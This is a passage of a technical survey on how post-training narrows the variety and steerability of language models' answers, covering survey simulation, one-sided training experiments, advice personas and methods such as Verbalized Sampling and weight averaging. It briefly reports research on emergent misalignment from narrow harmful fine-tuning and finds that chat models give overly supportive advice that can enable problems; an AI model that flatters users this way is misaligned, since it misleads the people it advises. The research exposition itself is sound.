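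Minority answers can also disappear when the majority holds an extreme view. Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, simulated 2,012 Singaporean respondents to the World Values Survey with GPT-5.4, which received 14 demographic facts about each person. They drew 30 sets of answers per person at a temperature of 1, so the answers could vary if the model represented the different people who fit each description. Averaged over 27 questions, the model's answers had only 24% of the human standard deviation when it answered in small batches and 23% when it answered all the questions at once.

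Some of the questions asked how justifiable an act is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The model's figures here come from the small batches:

| Act | People's average | Model's average | People's standard deviation | Model's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.00 |
| Claiming benefits fraudulently | 2.51 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 0.00 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 2.99 | 2.08 |
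| Death penalty | 4.70 | 5.39 | 2.99 | 0.64 |

People's average answer for theft was 1.33, so at most a third of them chose anything above 1. The model gave the most extreme answer every time. It did the same for six other acts, including bribery and political violence, and its answers to one question about immigration didn't vary either. It is fair to describe public opinion as nearly unanimous on theft, but less so on benefit fraud, where people's answers varied twice as much.

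Lam and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 represented homosexuality as a live moral dispute in Singapore, because the spread of its answers was 70% of the human spread. Its answers were also much more accepting than people's, by 1.7 points on average. The study did not test GPT-5.4's base model, so any of these errors could predate post-training.

### Lost extreme answers

The loss is the opposite for the death penalty, where people's views varied widely but the model's answers clustered around 5 and 6. The answers had an average of 5.39 and a standard deviation of 0.64, so at most about 2% of them can have been at either end of the scale. People who think the death penalty is never or always justifiable have almost no counterpart in the simulation, whether or not those views are rare in Singapore.

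*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) counted how often simulated respondents chose the ends and the middle of a scale. On average, they chose an endpoint, such as "strongly agree", 22 percentage points less often than people did and the midpoint 17 points more often. Each simulated respondent's answers also varied less from one question to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.79 scale points compared with 1.19 for a person.

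Correlations can miss this problem completely, as they can with predictions of people's play in strategic games. If a model moves every answer halfway towards the midpoint, the correlations stay the same, but nobody strongly agrees or disagrees any more. This is a serious flaw when a survey is meant to measure how many people feel strongly.

Some of the loss of variety may come from asking models for a number. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reviews studies that asked models to give ratings directly and notes that the answers cluster around typical values and vary much less than people's. A model might express a strong view in words and still give a typical rating, such as a 4.

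The evidence that post-training removes extreme answers is indirect. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* found that SFT halved the spread of answers on the World Values Survey, and a fall that large means fewer answers far from the average. But as the answers about theft show, the spread can also fall because all the answers have moved to the same end of the scale. Counting the same model's answers at either end of the scale before and after each stage of post-training would settle the question.

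## Whether instructions can still bring out an opposing perspective

A model that never picks "strongly agree" when simulating a survey respondent might still pick it when told to answer as someone with strong views. If it does, the user only has to add one sentence to get past the narrow default. If the instruction changes nothing, a user with an unusual preference has no practical way to get a suitable answer. Checking whether instructions change the answers is therefore the most direct test of what a model can still represent. But a failed instruction doesn't prove that the model has lost the style, because a different wording might work.

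Comparisons of released models rarely show why steerability changed, because developers alter many things at once. The one-sided training experiments by Dierking and colleagues, described earlier, isolate one possible cause. Besides measuring the effect on defaults, the researchers tested throughout training whether the models could still take the other side.

### Training toward one side

Their questions came from CDEval, a set of 2,953 everyday dilemmas that each have two reasonable answers. The two answers lie at opposite poles of one of six cultural-value dimensions, such as predictability against openness to uncertainty. In one question on that dimension, a traveller can either settle every detail beforehand or keep the plans flexible. The researchers put each question to the model in three ways:

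- The default prompt asks which of the two the model would do.
- The steering prompt states a principle, such as preferring clear structure, and tells the model to follow it even against its own preference.
- The recognition prompt states the same principle and asks which answer fits it better, adding that this is not a question about the model's preference.

A question counted as steerable only if the model chose the detailed plan when told to value structure and the flexible one when told to value openness. The recognition test also required both matches. A model that guessed each time would pass 25% of the questions on either test, and a model that always chose the same answer would pass none.

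For each dimension, the researchers trained one copy of a model toward each pole, using 219 to 254 questions. They kept all questions about work and family for testing, along with a third of the rest. They applied SFT to Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. They also applied RLHF to Llama and DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI had already post-trained.

The table shows the results for Llama with SFT, averaged over the 12 copies, and after a repair described below. For the last two columns, the model answered in its own words, and another model rated the answer's position from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced and 7 is fully on the side named in the column heading.

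| Stage | Trained side chosen by default | Steerable | Both sides recognised | Own words: trained side, by default | Own words: opposing side, when told to take it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 88% | 76% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| After one-sided SFT | 100% | 0.9% | 11% | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| After the repair | 90% | 95% | 94% | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Steerability had already dropped to 27% after 48 training updates. The final result was about the same on work and family, at 1%, so the models had learned to favour one side of a value rather than particular answers.

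The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. When told to take the opposing side, the trained models still leaned toward it on average in these answers, even though they almost never chose that side's option in the multiple-choice test. The loss therefore matters more to someone whose agent has to book a flexible trip than to someone who wants to read the case for one.

The DPO runs show most clearly that a model can have a narrow default and still be steerable. With λ = 2, GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side by default almost every time but remained steerable on more than 80% of questions. With λ = 0.05, its default was equally narrow, but it was steerable on fewer than 25% of questions. Stronger optimisation therefore kept reducing steerability after the default had little variety left.

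The RLHF results are less consistent. As λ fell from 0.2 to 0.001, the share of default answers on the trained side rose from 52% to 92%, and multiple-choice steerability fell faster. But when the models answered in their own words, steerability ended lower at λ = 0.1 (4.3) than at λ = 0.001 (5.4). The models trained at λ = 0.1 put only 13% of their probability on the two answer letters, and the judge rejected nearly a third of their written answers as malformed. Training seems to have damaged these models' answers in general, which makes the effect of λ hard to isolate.

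Dierking and colleagues also trained reward models on raters who disagreed. With a 75/25 split and λ = 0.001, the language model's default matched the majority's preference 93% of the time, about the same as with unanimous raters. With a 55/45 split, it did so 70% of the time. The reward models for the narrower split barely distinguished the two answers and often scored the minority's answer higher.

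### Failing to recognise a view and failing to follow it

A model may fail to follow a request for a flexible trip because it cannot identify the flexible answer, or because it can identify it but gives the other answer anyway. Dierking and colleagues call these "can't" and "won't" failures. In their tests, recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. They conclude that "won't" failures explain only a small share of the loss.

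The recognition test may underestimate what the models understood, because it uses the same pairs of answers as the steering test. Training had rewarded the models for choosing the trained side's answer from such pairs. A model that had learned to do this would fail both tests even if it still understood both principles. The scores fit this explanation. Llama passed the recognition test on 11% of questions, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so it often gave the same answer whichever principle the prompt stated. Its written answers also show that it still had some grasp of the opposing side.

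A second experiment suggests that recognition and steerability are less closely linked than they look on CDEval. It used survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposite majority views. Before training, Llama followed instructions to answer as either group on 46% of the questions but passed the recognition test on only 13%, so it could be steered without passing the test on at least 33% of them. One-sided SFT raised recognition to 33%, while steerability fell to 31%.

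### Restoring steerability without changing the default

Dierking and colleagues restored steerability in the Llama models that had lost it by training them only on recognition questions, with correct answers for both poles. After a few updates, recognition and steerability both rose above 90% on new questions. By default, the models still mostly favored the trained side, although one of the 12 copies did so only 35% of the time. A developer can therefore keep a cautious default and still let users ask for something bolder.

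Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so some of the improvement may come from transfer between two similar tasks. This concern is serious because both prompts state a principle, offer two answers, and require the model to change its answer when the principle changes.

The models' written answers are better evidence, because those prompts offer no options to choose from. When told to take the opposing side, the repaired models scored 6.6, slightly higher than the models did before any one-sided training. But this average leaves out malformed answers, which made up 13% of all answers and 79% of one copy's answers. A stricter test would convey the perspective in another form, such as a user's past decisions. Even so, a perspective that returns after so little training was probably hard to reach rather than erased.

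### Learning a person's views from examples

Sorensen and colleagues tested how well examples steer existing models. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on Spectrum Suite, which has more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources. In many tasks, the model must predict one person's next answer from a description of the task and that person's earlier answers. For the tuned models, the researchers tried three prompt formats and reported the best result.

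| Kind of task | Comparisons | Tuned model significantly better | No significant difference | Tuned model significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting to a person or other source | 76 | 7 | 33 | 35 |
| General abilities | 24 | 8 | 13 | 2 |

The published counts omit one comparison in each row. Two of the seven gains came from predicting which chatbot replies a person would prefer, a task close to what post-training teaches directly.

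In the general-ability tasks, as in the earlier translation example, examples only need to bring out abilities the model already has. But to predict a stranger's choices, the model has to start by giving several possibilities some probability, then adjust those probabilities to fit the examples. This is harder if the model starts out overconfident.

Suppose a bold investor picks the 90% allocation four times in five, a balanced investor 15% of the time and a cautious one 5%. One model starts by giving a stranger a 30% chance of being cautious, 40% of being balanced and 30% of being bold. Another starts with 2%, 96% and 2%. If both update correctly, the probability that the stranger is bold changes as follows:

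| 90% allocations seen | Broad starting beliefs | Narrow starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2% |
| 1 | 76% | 10% |
| 2 | 95% | 37% |
| 3 | 99% | 76% |

The second model needs three examples to learn what the first learns from one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest three explanations but do not test them. The first, which fits this difference, is that instruction tuning creates strong expectations that are hard to override with examples. The other two are too much training on questions with a single right answer and overfitting to particular benchmarks.

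Tuning sometimes reduced accuracy only slightly. When predicting individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, the tuned models were 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than their base models. But Gemma's average loss, −ln p for the answer the person actually gave, rose from 1.5 to 4.1, which corresponds to a typical probability falling from 22% to under 2%. The tuned Gemma's best guess was right nearly as often as before, but the model gave far too little probability to other answers.

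### Post-training with many aims

Dierking and colleagues trained on a few hundred questions about one value, with every answer favouring the same side, and they do not present this as a model of ordinary post-training. A commercial model learns from many tasks, including many where the right reply depends on an instruction. Like recognition training, these tasks reward the model for changing its answer when the prompt changes. Ordinary post-training is therefore likely to preserve steerability by instruction better than one-sided training does, and may even improve it.

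Several results suggest that instructions can still bring out an opposing perspective after post-training. In the risk survey by Wang, Li and Chen, instruction tuning nearly tripled the gap between Llama's responses to bold and cautious prompts. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) compared six post-trained models and found that those with more training in following system prompts (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) responded more strongly to personas. These models also lost more accuracy on a general knowledge test when given a persona.

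The broadest evidence comes from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They gave ten post-trained models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro, dilemmas in which two of ten basic values conflict. In one, a government proposes total data surveillance to prevent terrorism. The models answered neutrally, as a security official, and as a civil-rights activist, and GPT-4o rated how strongly each reply expressed the value in question.

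In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most strongly when its assigned role supported it and least strongly when the role opposed it. The researchers also told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to let a single value govern all their decisions. That value then ranked first in all 20 cases, including power, which had ranked ninth in one model and tenth in the other without the instruction.

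A model can move towards the value a prompt asks for without moving far enough. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, "steerability with intensity", under which a reply must also express a value as strongly as the prompt asks. The models differ a good deal by this standard. Zhang and Xiao's team subtracted each model's average from its ratings, which ran from 1 to 6. In a role that favoured power, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both count as successes in the 93, with scores for that value of 2.42 and −0.42 respectively, so GPT-5.6 Sol still rated power below its average for all values.

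Some traits also resist instructions more than others. In tests reported in *DIAL* (2026), a system prompt raised the average score for a requested trait from 11 to 69 out of 100. Humour and optimism reached 96 or more, but impoliteness and apathy only just passed 50, and requests for an evil character had no effect. Developers presumably want models to resist requests for an evil character, but the middling scores for impoliteness and apathy matter more for decision styles, since users may legitimately want a blunt or detached adviser. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) attributes such resistance to the model's strong habits as a helpful assistant, and improved steering toward different viewpoints by up to 13% by amplifying the system prompt's effect on the model's word choices. If amplifying the model's existing response to a prompt is enough, the model must still have at least some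 of the ability.

These results don't show that post-training as a whole made the models more steerable, because most of the comparisons lack a base model. Zhang and Xiao's team tested one pair, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B, and found that assigned roles shifted both in the expected direction.

*AntiPaSTO* (2026) measured how steerable Olmo 3 was at each training stage, but it steered the model by altering its internal activity rather than its instructions. The base model's steering score was 0. In the Instruct line, the score rose to 1.8 after SFT, then fell to 0.6 after DPO and 0.3 in the final model. In the Think line, it was 4.2 after SFT, 1.2 after DPO and 6.4 in the final model. If the same holds for instructions, post-training can help or harm steerability depending on the stage and the data, much as it can with variety.

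One-sided training is closer to how a company fine-tunes a finished model for a narrow purpose. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, by Costa and Vicente, proposes that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data weakens a model's ability to play distinct characters and keep each one consistent. Experiments by Dierking and colleagues suggest that harmless but one-sided data could have a similar effect.

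### When nobody names the perspective

In steering tests, researchers tell the model which view to take, but users seldom do. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) makes this distinction for user profiles, which describe a person without specifying how the model should act. Similarly, someone seeking advice while in denial about a failing relationship is unlikely to ask to be challenged, so a good adviser has to work out that they need it.

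In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) took 1,280 situations from Reddit advice forums and sorted the replies into five approaches. Three are constructive: support, challenge and practical help. The other two are failed versions of support and challenge, in which comfort enables a problem or challenge is merely cynical. Of the highly rated human replies, 46% were supportive, compared with 91% to nearly 100% of those from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

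In Olmo 3 7B, the share of supportive replies rose from 27% in the base model to 70% after SFT and 78% after DPO, then fell to 74% in the final Instruct model. The shift toward reassurance appeared with all three AI judges, but a loss of variety appeared with only one, so there is stronger evidence for the shift than for the narrowing. The base model was not a good adviser either, since its approach matched the human reply's only slightly more often than chance.

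The Instruct model could challenge people constructively, but rarely did. In situations where the human reply called for a challenge, it produced at least one constructive challenge in six attempts only 8% of the time. Guidance drawn from the human reply raised that figure to between 22% and 23%.

Kumar and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict which approach fit the situation from the model's internal activity just before it replied. Across the three constructive approaches, the classifier was right 65% of the time, while the model's replies took the fitting approach only 31% of the time. For situations that called for a challenge, the figures were 75% and 5%. This gap resembles a "won't" failure, in which the model has the information but does not act on it. But a classifier given only the model's initial encoding of the words in the post was right 60% of the time, so much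 of the information was in the wording, and the model may never have used it to choose an approach.

Training on the human replies brought back variety but made the advice worse. Where the human reply was a constructive challenge, 57% to 68% of the trained models' replies were cynical. People experienced in giving advice ranked these models above the original only about a quarter of the time.

A better method trained the model on its own replies, using the human replies only to choose the approach. The model wrote several replies, some with guidance, and trained on the one whose approach was closest to the human's. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the quality of the advice. The resulting model challenged people constructively in 51% of the situations that warranted it and 6% of those that did not. Human raters expected its replies to be more helpful in the longer term than the original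 model's 56% of the time, and liked the two models' replies about equally in the moment. They also thought its advice was more likely to cause harm, whereas the AI judges had predicted less harm.

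## Recovering variety through prompts and sampling

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can change how they sample from it and what they ask. The simplest change is to raise the temperature T, which replaces each probability p_i with

p_i^(1/T) / Σ p_j^(1/T).

### What temperature can recover

If a model gives a cautious answer 98% of the time and a bold one 2%, the odds are 49 to 1. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of the odds, so they become 7 to 1, or 87.5% cautious and 12.5% bold. Reaching 60% cautious and 40% bold takes a temperature of ln 49/ln 1.5, or about 9.6. At that setting, a nonsensical token that was a million times less likely than the best one becomes only about four times less likely. With tens of thousands of tokens to choose from, the model would write almost nothing but nonsense.

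Software could apply a high temperature only to the token that states the choice. But a temperature high enough to even out a 98/2 split where people are divided would also even out a 98/2 split that matches how people really answer. Temperature also never changes which answer leads, because raising probabilities to a positive power keeps their order. If 60% of people prefer the bold answer and the model favors the other one, a higher temperature can bring the model close to an even split but can never make the bold answer lead.

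The odds in real models can be much larger than 49 to 1. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested whether GPT-4o could match target distributions, such as giving one answer 70% of the time and another 30%. On some targets, the odds between its top two answers exceeded e¹⁴, or about a million to one. Turning such odds into 70/30 would take a temperature near 17, but the developer's interface allows at most 2.

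Liu and colleagues applied temperature directly to the probabilities of the answer letters, which is a favourable test because a high temperature can't spoil any text. Their averages for two models imply that, on contested US survey questions, the distance from people's answers fell from 0.61 at a temperature of 0 to 0.47 at a temperature of 2, so most of the error remained.

Raising the sampling temperature added little variety in two studies. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) raised it from 0.7 to 1.0 and found almost no change in the range of opinions that chat models expressed. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that open-ended replies stayed similar in meaning even at high temperatures.

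In *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, Özkan (2026) simulated Turkish respondents to the World Values Survey at temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, and the standard deviation of the answers stayed at about half the human figure. Özkan argues that the simulated people differ too little from one another, which randomness in each person's answers cannot fix. But more randomness in each simulated person's answers would also widen the spread of the pooled answers, so the model's probabilities were probably too concentrated for these temperatures to make much difference.

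### Asking for several answers at once

If a model nearly always gives its most likely reply, asking it for a joke about coffee five times produces the same joke five times. But its most likely reply to a request for five jokes is a list of five different ones. Zhang and colleagues, who blame narrowing partly on raters' taste for typical text, use this in a method they call Verbalized Sampling:

1. The prompt asks for several answers to the same question, each with a probability.
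2. Software reads the list and, if necessary, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one.
3. The software draws one answer, either according to those probabilities or with equal chances. If the user wants a varied set, it keeps them all.

For the investment question, the model might list 10%, 50% and 90% with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. A random number generator then picks one of the three using those probabilities, whereas the model would almost always pick the same one.

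On creative writing, the method raised the average difference in meaning between outputs to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, this measure was 22.5% for the base model and 5.3% after DPO, and Verbalized Sampling brought it back to about 15%. People also rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

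| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for a list, while for stories, asking for probabilities also seems to have mattered. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling did about as well as, or worse than, a plain request for all the answers. When GPT-4o listed up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the known answers, compared with 87% and 78% for two versions that also asked for probabilities.

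A list can look more random than it is, as an example from Zhang's team shows. When asked 100 times to name a US state, Claude 4 Sonnet answered California 95 times and named only one other state. With Verbalized Sampling, it gave 100 answers in five lists of 20. California appeared five times, and the answers covered 20 of the 50 states. If no list repeated a state, all five must have contained the same 20 states.

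The stated probabilities can still be informative. When the model listed all 50 states, its stated probabilities were much closer than the frequencies from ordinary prompting to how often each state appears in a large collection of web pages. But people asked to name a state might not match the frequencies in web text.

In the best test against human behaviour, nine models played the person being persuaded in conversations about donating to a charity. The score was the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of simulated and real donations, where zero is a perfect match. Ordinary prompting averaged 0.39, asking for a plain list 0.29, and two versions of Verbalized Sampling 0.25 and 0.20. The better version ignored the stated probabilities and picked a candidate at random, although it also let the model decide how many candidates to write. Verbalized Sampling matched the overall distribution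 of donations more closely, but it barely improved predictions for individual donors, whose average error fell from 0.65 to 0.63.

Longer lists take more tokens and time, and quality tends to fall as they grow, especially for weaker models. The quality score for Llama 3.1 70B's poems fell from 48.7 to 41.5 with either kind of list, while scores for larger closed models fell little. The refusal rate for harmful requests stayed above 97%.

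In Özkan's Turkish data, Verbalized Sampling reduced the total variation distance from the real answers by 0.07 to 0.10 in three model families. But it spread the answers too widely, raising the standard deviation from 40–56% of the human figure to 126–137%. Narrowing the distribution while holding its average fixed brought one model down to 111% and improved the match a little further. Sharpening the distribution without holding the average fixed made the match worse because the average moved.

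### What a model states and what it does

A further step is to ask the model what percentage of a population would choose each answer, so that it no longer has to act as a member of the group. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* tested both approaches with GPT-4o on 100 US opinion questions. The model answered as each of 100 people described by race, sex, age, education, income and party, and the researchers pooled the answers. Separately, it stated the population's percentages in a single reply. The pooled answers were 0.46 away from the real ones, and the stated percentages were 0.22 away. Describing the actual respondents instead didn't bring the pooled answers closer. Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, they were 0.34 away, compared with 0.49 for the pooled answers.

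The personas did badly mainly because their answers rarely varied. In a smaller test with 50 repeats, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer every time.

Liu's team found a similar gap in three open post-trained models on the World Values Survey. On a scale from 0 to 1, the entropy of people's answers averaged 0.77. The entropy of the models' own answers, measured from the probabilities of the answer letters, was between 0.17 and 0.51, while that of their stated percentages was between 0.83 and 0.87. The answer with the highest stated percentage was about as close to people's most common answer as the models' own top answer was. The advantage of stated percentages therefore comes mostly from how they are spread across the answers, not from better predictions of what most people think.

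A flat distribution of answers can also score well by accident. Of 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the percentages that OLMo 3.1 32B stated when the prompt named no country. The model had been trained on almost no Mongolian text, but Mongolians happened to split almost evenly on many questions.

To describe both knowledge and behaviour, Liu and colleagues mix the two distributions:

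D = w · D_enacted + (1 − w) · D_stated.

D blends the percentages a model states with those it acts on, and w is the weight on its actions. The weight is fitted so that D stays close to the stated percentages but usually ranks the model's actual answer first. Suppose a model picks the first of two answers 98% of the time but states a 45/55 split. A weight of 0.1 gives 50.3/49.7, which is just enough to put the first answer back in the lead. Across six models and three surveys, the leading answer then matched the model's behaviour 96% of the time instead of 72%, but the average distance from people's answers rose from 0.29 to 0.34.

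Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know what users will receive should look at the enacted answers. Someone who wants to estimate public opinion gains nothing from preserving the model's top answer when that answer is wrong. If people in the example actually split 40/60, mixing doubles the error from 0.05 to 0.10.

Software can also choose answers at random according to percentages the model states, as in Verbalized Sampling. Drawing separately for each question would still lose the tendency of the same person to invest cautiously and choose generous insurance. Özkan therefore proposes asking the model once per question for the population's percentages, then assigning the answers to characters whose profiles fit them. The number of model calls doesn't grow with the population, but the method depends on the profiles containing whatever makes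 people choose differently.

### Personas, examples and groups of agents

Yao tested how much detail a persona needs. Seven chat models answered 100 open-ended questions on topics such as religion, gender and economic policy. They answered either with no persona or as one of 20 people, whose descriptions ranged from one sentence about an occupation to a 150-word biography. Another model extracted the opinions from each reply, and Yao measured how much the opinions differed in meaning.

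The single sentence produced most of the gain on most models, about 2.5 times as much as the best simple alternative, assigning a personality such as "analytical and cautious". Telling the model to consider diverse perspectives had almost no effect. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location to the occupation reduced the range on three of the seven models, and the long biographies recovered some of that lost range. Using more people helped more than describing each one in greater depth.

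Yao suggests that demographic details may trigger stereotypes, but the study doesn't test this. It measures which opinions appear, not how many people hold them, so an implausible opinion counts as much as a common one. The one-sentence roles clearly add range, but that doesn't show that real teachers or mechanics would say the same things.

Özkan compared language models' answers with real survey answers. Giving the models invented backstories made the match worse by 10 to 11 percentage points and cut the standard deviation to between 20% and 37% of the human figure. Özkan attributes this to the models role-playing a type of person. By contrast, adding a respondent's real answers to five questions about values improved two models' predictions of ten other attitudes by about three to four points over demographics alone.

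Even personas built from real survey answers can mostly make the same choice. In a simulation of a past Turkish election, the largest party received 88% of the personas' votes, compared with 42.6% in reality. The survey answers could not distinguish supporters of some rival parties, but a good simulation would have spread those uncertain votes across the parties.

Small changes to the prompt can make such fixed answers more varied. The study that compared GPT-4o's stated and pooled answers also varied the order of the options, the wording of the question and the position of the persona from one call to the next. This reduced the distance from real opinions from 0.46 to 0.36, while changing only spaces and punctuation did not help. Shuffling options can spread answers simply because models favour certain positions, but at least part of the added variety here was real, because the gaps between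 simulated Democrats and Republicans also moved closer to the real gaps, with the correlation rising from 0.57 to 0.68.

In the same study's tests with known target distributions, adding examples of varied answers to the prompt reduced the average distance to the target only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.50. Examples may still help a model learn one person's views, as in the tests by Sorensen and colleagues, but that steers the model toward particular views rather than sampling a range of them. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prompting the model to reason in several languages does widen its coverage of cultural values.

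Discussion among agents adds opinions but also makes the agents' opinions more alike. Yao had five personas discuss each question for three rounds, and compared this with interviewing each persona alone, using two neutral follow-up questions. Adjusted for chance, about half the kinds of opinion found by either method were missing from the other, so using both finds the widest range. But detailed personas increased the number of kinds of opinion by only 15% in the discussions, compared with 82% in the interviews. Telling the group to seek disagreement did not widen the range. Collecting judgments before the agents see one another's replies keeps those judgments independent.

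### Combining a base model with its tuned version

A user with access to the weights can recover some of the base model's variety directly. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) first compared the variety and quality of replies from the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B. Ten replies to the same open-ended prompt fell into an average of 8.1 groups by meaning for the base model and 2.6 for the tuned model. A reward model scored the base model's replies at 1.3 and the tuned model's at 7.6.

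The method switches between the two models while generating text. In one version, the base model chooses the next word whenever its most likely token has a probability below a threshold γ, and the tuned model chooses otherwise. Suppose the next word is an allocation, and the base model gives the three options probabilities of 20%, 70% and 10%. With γ = 0.8, the base model chooses because 70% is below the threshold, so any of the three investors' allocations can appear. With γ = 0.5, the tuned model chooses and will probably write 50%. The better versions also leave punctuation or function words such as "and" to the tuned model, which keeps the text orderly.

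The best version improved a combined measure of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest other methods that needed no training, and human ratings supported the result. The tests covered instructions, dialogue and stories, not decisions. When the base model picks the allocation, it reproduces the mix it learned from web text, which may not match any population of investors. It may also be worse at following a request for a bold answer, as the base models were in the risk survey by Wang, Li and Chen.

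Averaging the weights produces a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either original. This is equivalent to adding only a fraction α of post-training's changes to the base weights, as in the experiment described earlier.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that such mixtures recover calibration, so the model's confidence again matches how often it is right, while accuracy stays the same or improves. *EpiCaR* (2026) reports that the best mixture is often more accurate than either of the models it combines. Good calibration on factual questions doesn't guarantee a match with human opinion, but the same averaging also affects sampling. In that earlier experiment, Qwen2.5 7B's average distance from the target distributions rose from 0.20 with the base weights to 0.46 with the tuned weights, so a smaller α recovers some of the loss.

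### Checking a remedy against people

The evidence for these methods differs a good deal depending on what a user wants to improve.

| Method | Default variety | Steerability | Distributional match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher temperature | Slight gain | None expected | Slight gain if the right answer leads |
| Verbalized Sampling | Clear gain | Not tested directly | Gain, often with too much spread |
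| Drawing from stated percentages | Gain | Depends on knowledge of the group | Clear gain |
| One-sentence roles | Clear gain | Not tested against real people | Not tested |
| Invented backstories | Mixed | No reliable gain | Loss |
| Varied wording and option order | Gain | Some gain between parties | Gain |
| Groups of agents | New opinions, some convergence | Not tested | Not tested |
| Switching between models | Clear gain | Not tested, may fall | Not tested |
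| Averaging weights | Probable gain | Not tested | Probable gain |

To check any of these methods, a user needs real answers from the intended population, preferably to questions that no one has published, because a model can reproduce results it has memorized. This almost certainly happened in Özkan, where one model's stated percentages came within 0.05 of a past election result, closer than the respondents' own reports of how they voted.

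The user can then run the whole procedure repeatedly, including any random draws, and calculate the total variation distance for each question. With 200 respondents and a 60/40 split, chance shifts the human percentages by about 3 points on average, so smaller differences between methods on a single question are weak evidence that one is better. The distance should be reported with the ratio of the model's standard deviation to the human one. In one of Özkan's tests, a slightly compressed distribution was only 0.12 away from the real one but had lost 11% of its spread.

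To test personas, the user can repeat Wu and Bodhwani's before-and-after comparison for each group. It also helps to change a detail that shouldn't matter. When Özkan did this, the irrelevant change moved the average opinion by 1.49 points on a ten-point scale, while a relevant change moved it by only 1.13. To test for a stable decision style, the user can give each simulated person two related choices, such as the investment and the insurance, and compare the frequency of each pair of answers with its frequency among real people.

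## Training methods that preserve or restore a range of answers

Prompts and sampling settings work around a model's narrow answers, whereas training can change the probabilities that produce them. A developer first has to decide what the training is for, because a method that achieves one aim can miss another. If a population splits 60/30/10 among three reasonable investments, a brainstorming tool may do best by offering all three equally often. A simulation should give each one as often as the population chooses it, and an adviser might need a mix that the developer chooses.

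### Keeping several good answers

In Olmo 3, most of the narrowing came from SFT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changed the SFT loss so that learning one answer takes less probability from the others. Suppose a model gives the 10%, 50% and 90% allocations probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, and the training example says 50%. One step of ordinary SFT lowers the other two scores in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.2 and 0.1 times the step size, and raises the score of the 50% allocation by 0.3. Their method, GEM, uses the loss

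Σ q(y) · [log π(y) − log π(y_t)], with q(y) ∝ π(y)^(1/b),

where y_t is the answer in the data and each step treats q as fixed. At b = 1 this is ordinary SFT. At b = 0.7, the value in their experiments, the two scores fall by 0.14 and 0.05, so the rarest answer loses half as much as before.

When the data contain only one answer, GEM slows narrowing but does not prevent it. The probability of that answer still rises towards one, but once it reaches 99%, GEM pushes down a single remaining alternative only about a seventh as hard as ordinary SFT would. When the data contain several answers, GEM spreads probability too evenly across them. Its optimum raises each answer's proportion in the data to a power b below one, so a 60/30/10 split becomes about 53/32/15.

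On Llama 3.1 8B, entropy was 0.76 after GEM and 0.42 after ordinary SFT. Both versions solved about 33% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt per problem, but with 100 attempts the GEM version solved 82.5% and the SFT version 75.5%. GEM also damaged the model's existing abilities less. The average score on six general tests fell by 0.3 points after GEM and by 1.5 points after ordinary SFT.

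Developers can also intervene in preference training, by choosing different pairs. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, left the DPO loss unchanged, with λ = 0.1, and selected each pair as follows:

1. The model writes many replies to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. Replies within a set distance of the highest score form one pool, and replies within the same distance of the lowest score form another.
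3. The chosen reply is the most unusual one in the high-scoring pool, and the rejected reply is the most typical one in the low-scoring pool.

They measured how unusual a reply was by the probability the model assigned to it, by how rare its words were, or by another model's rating.

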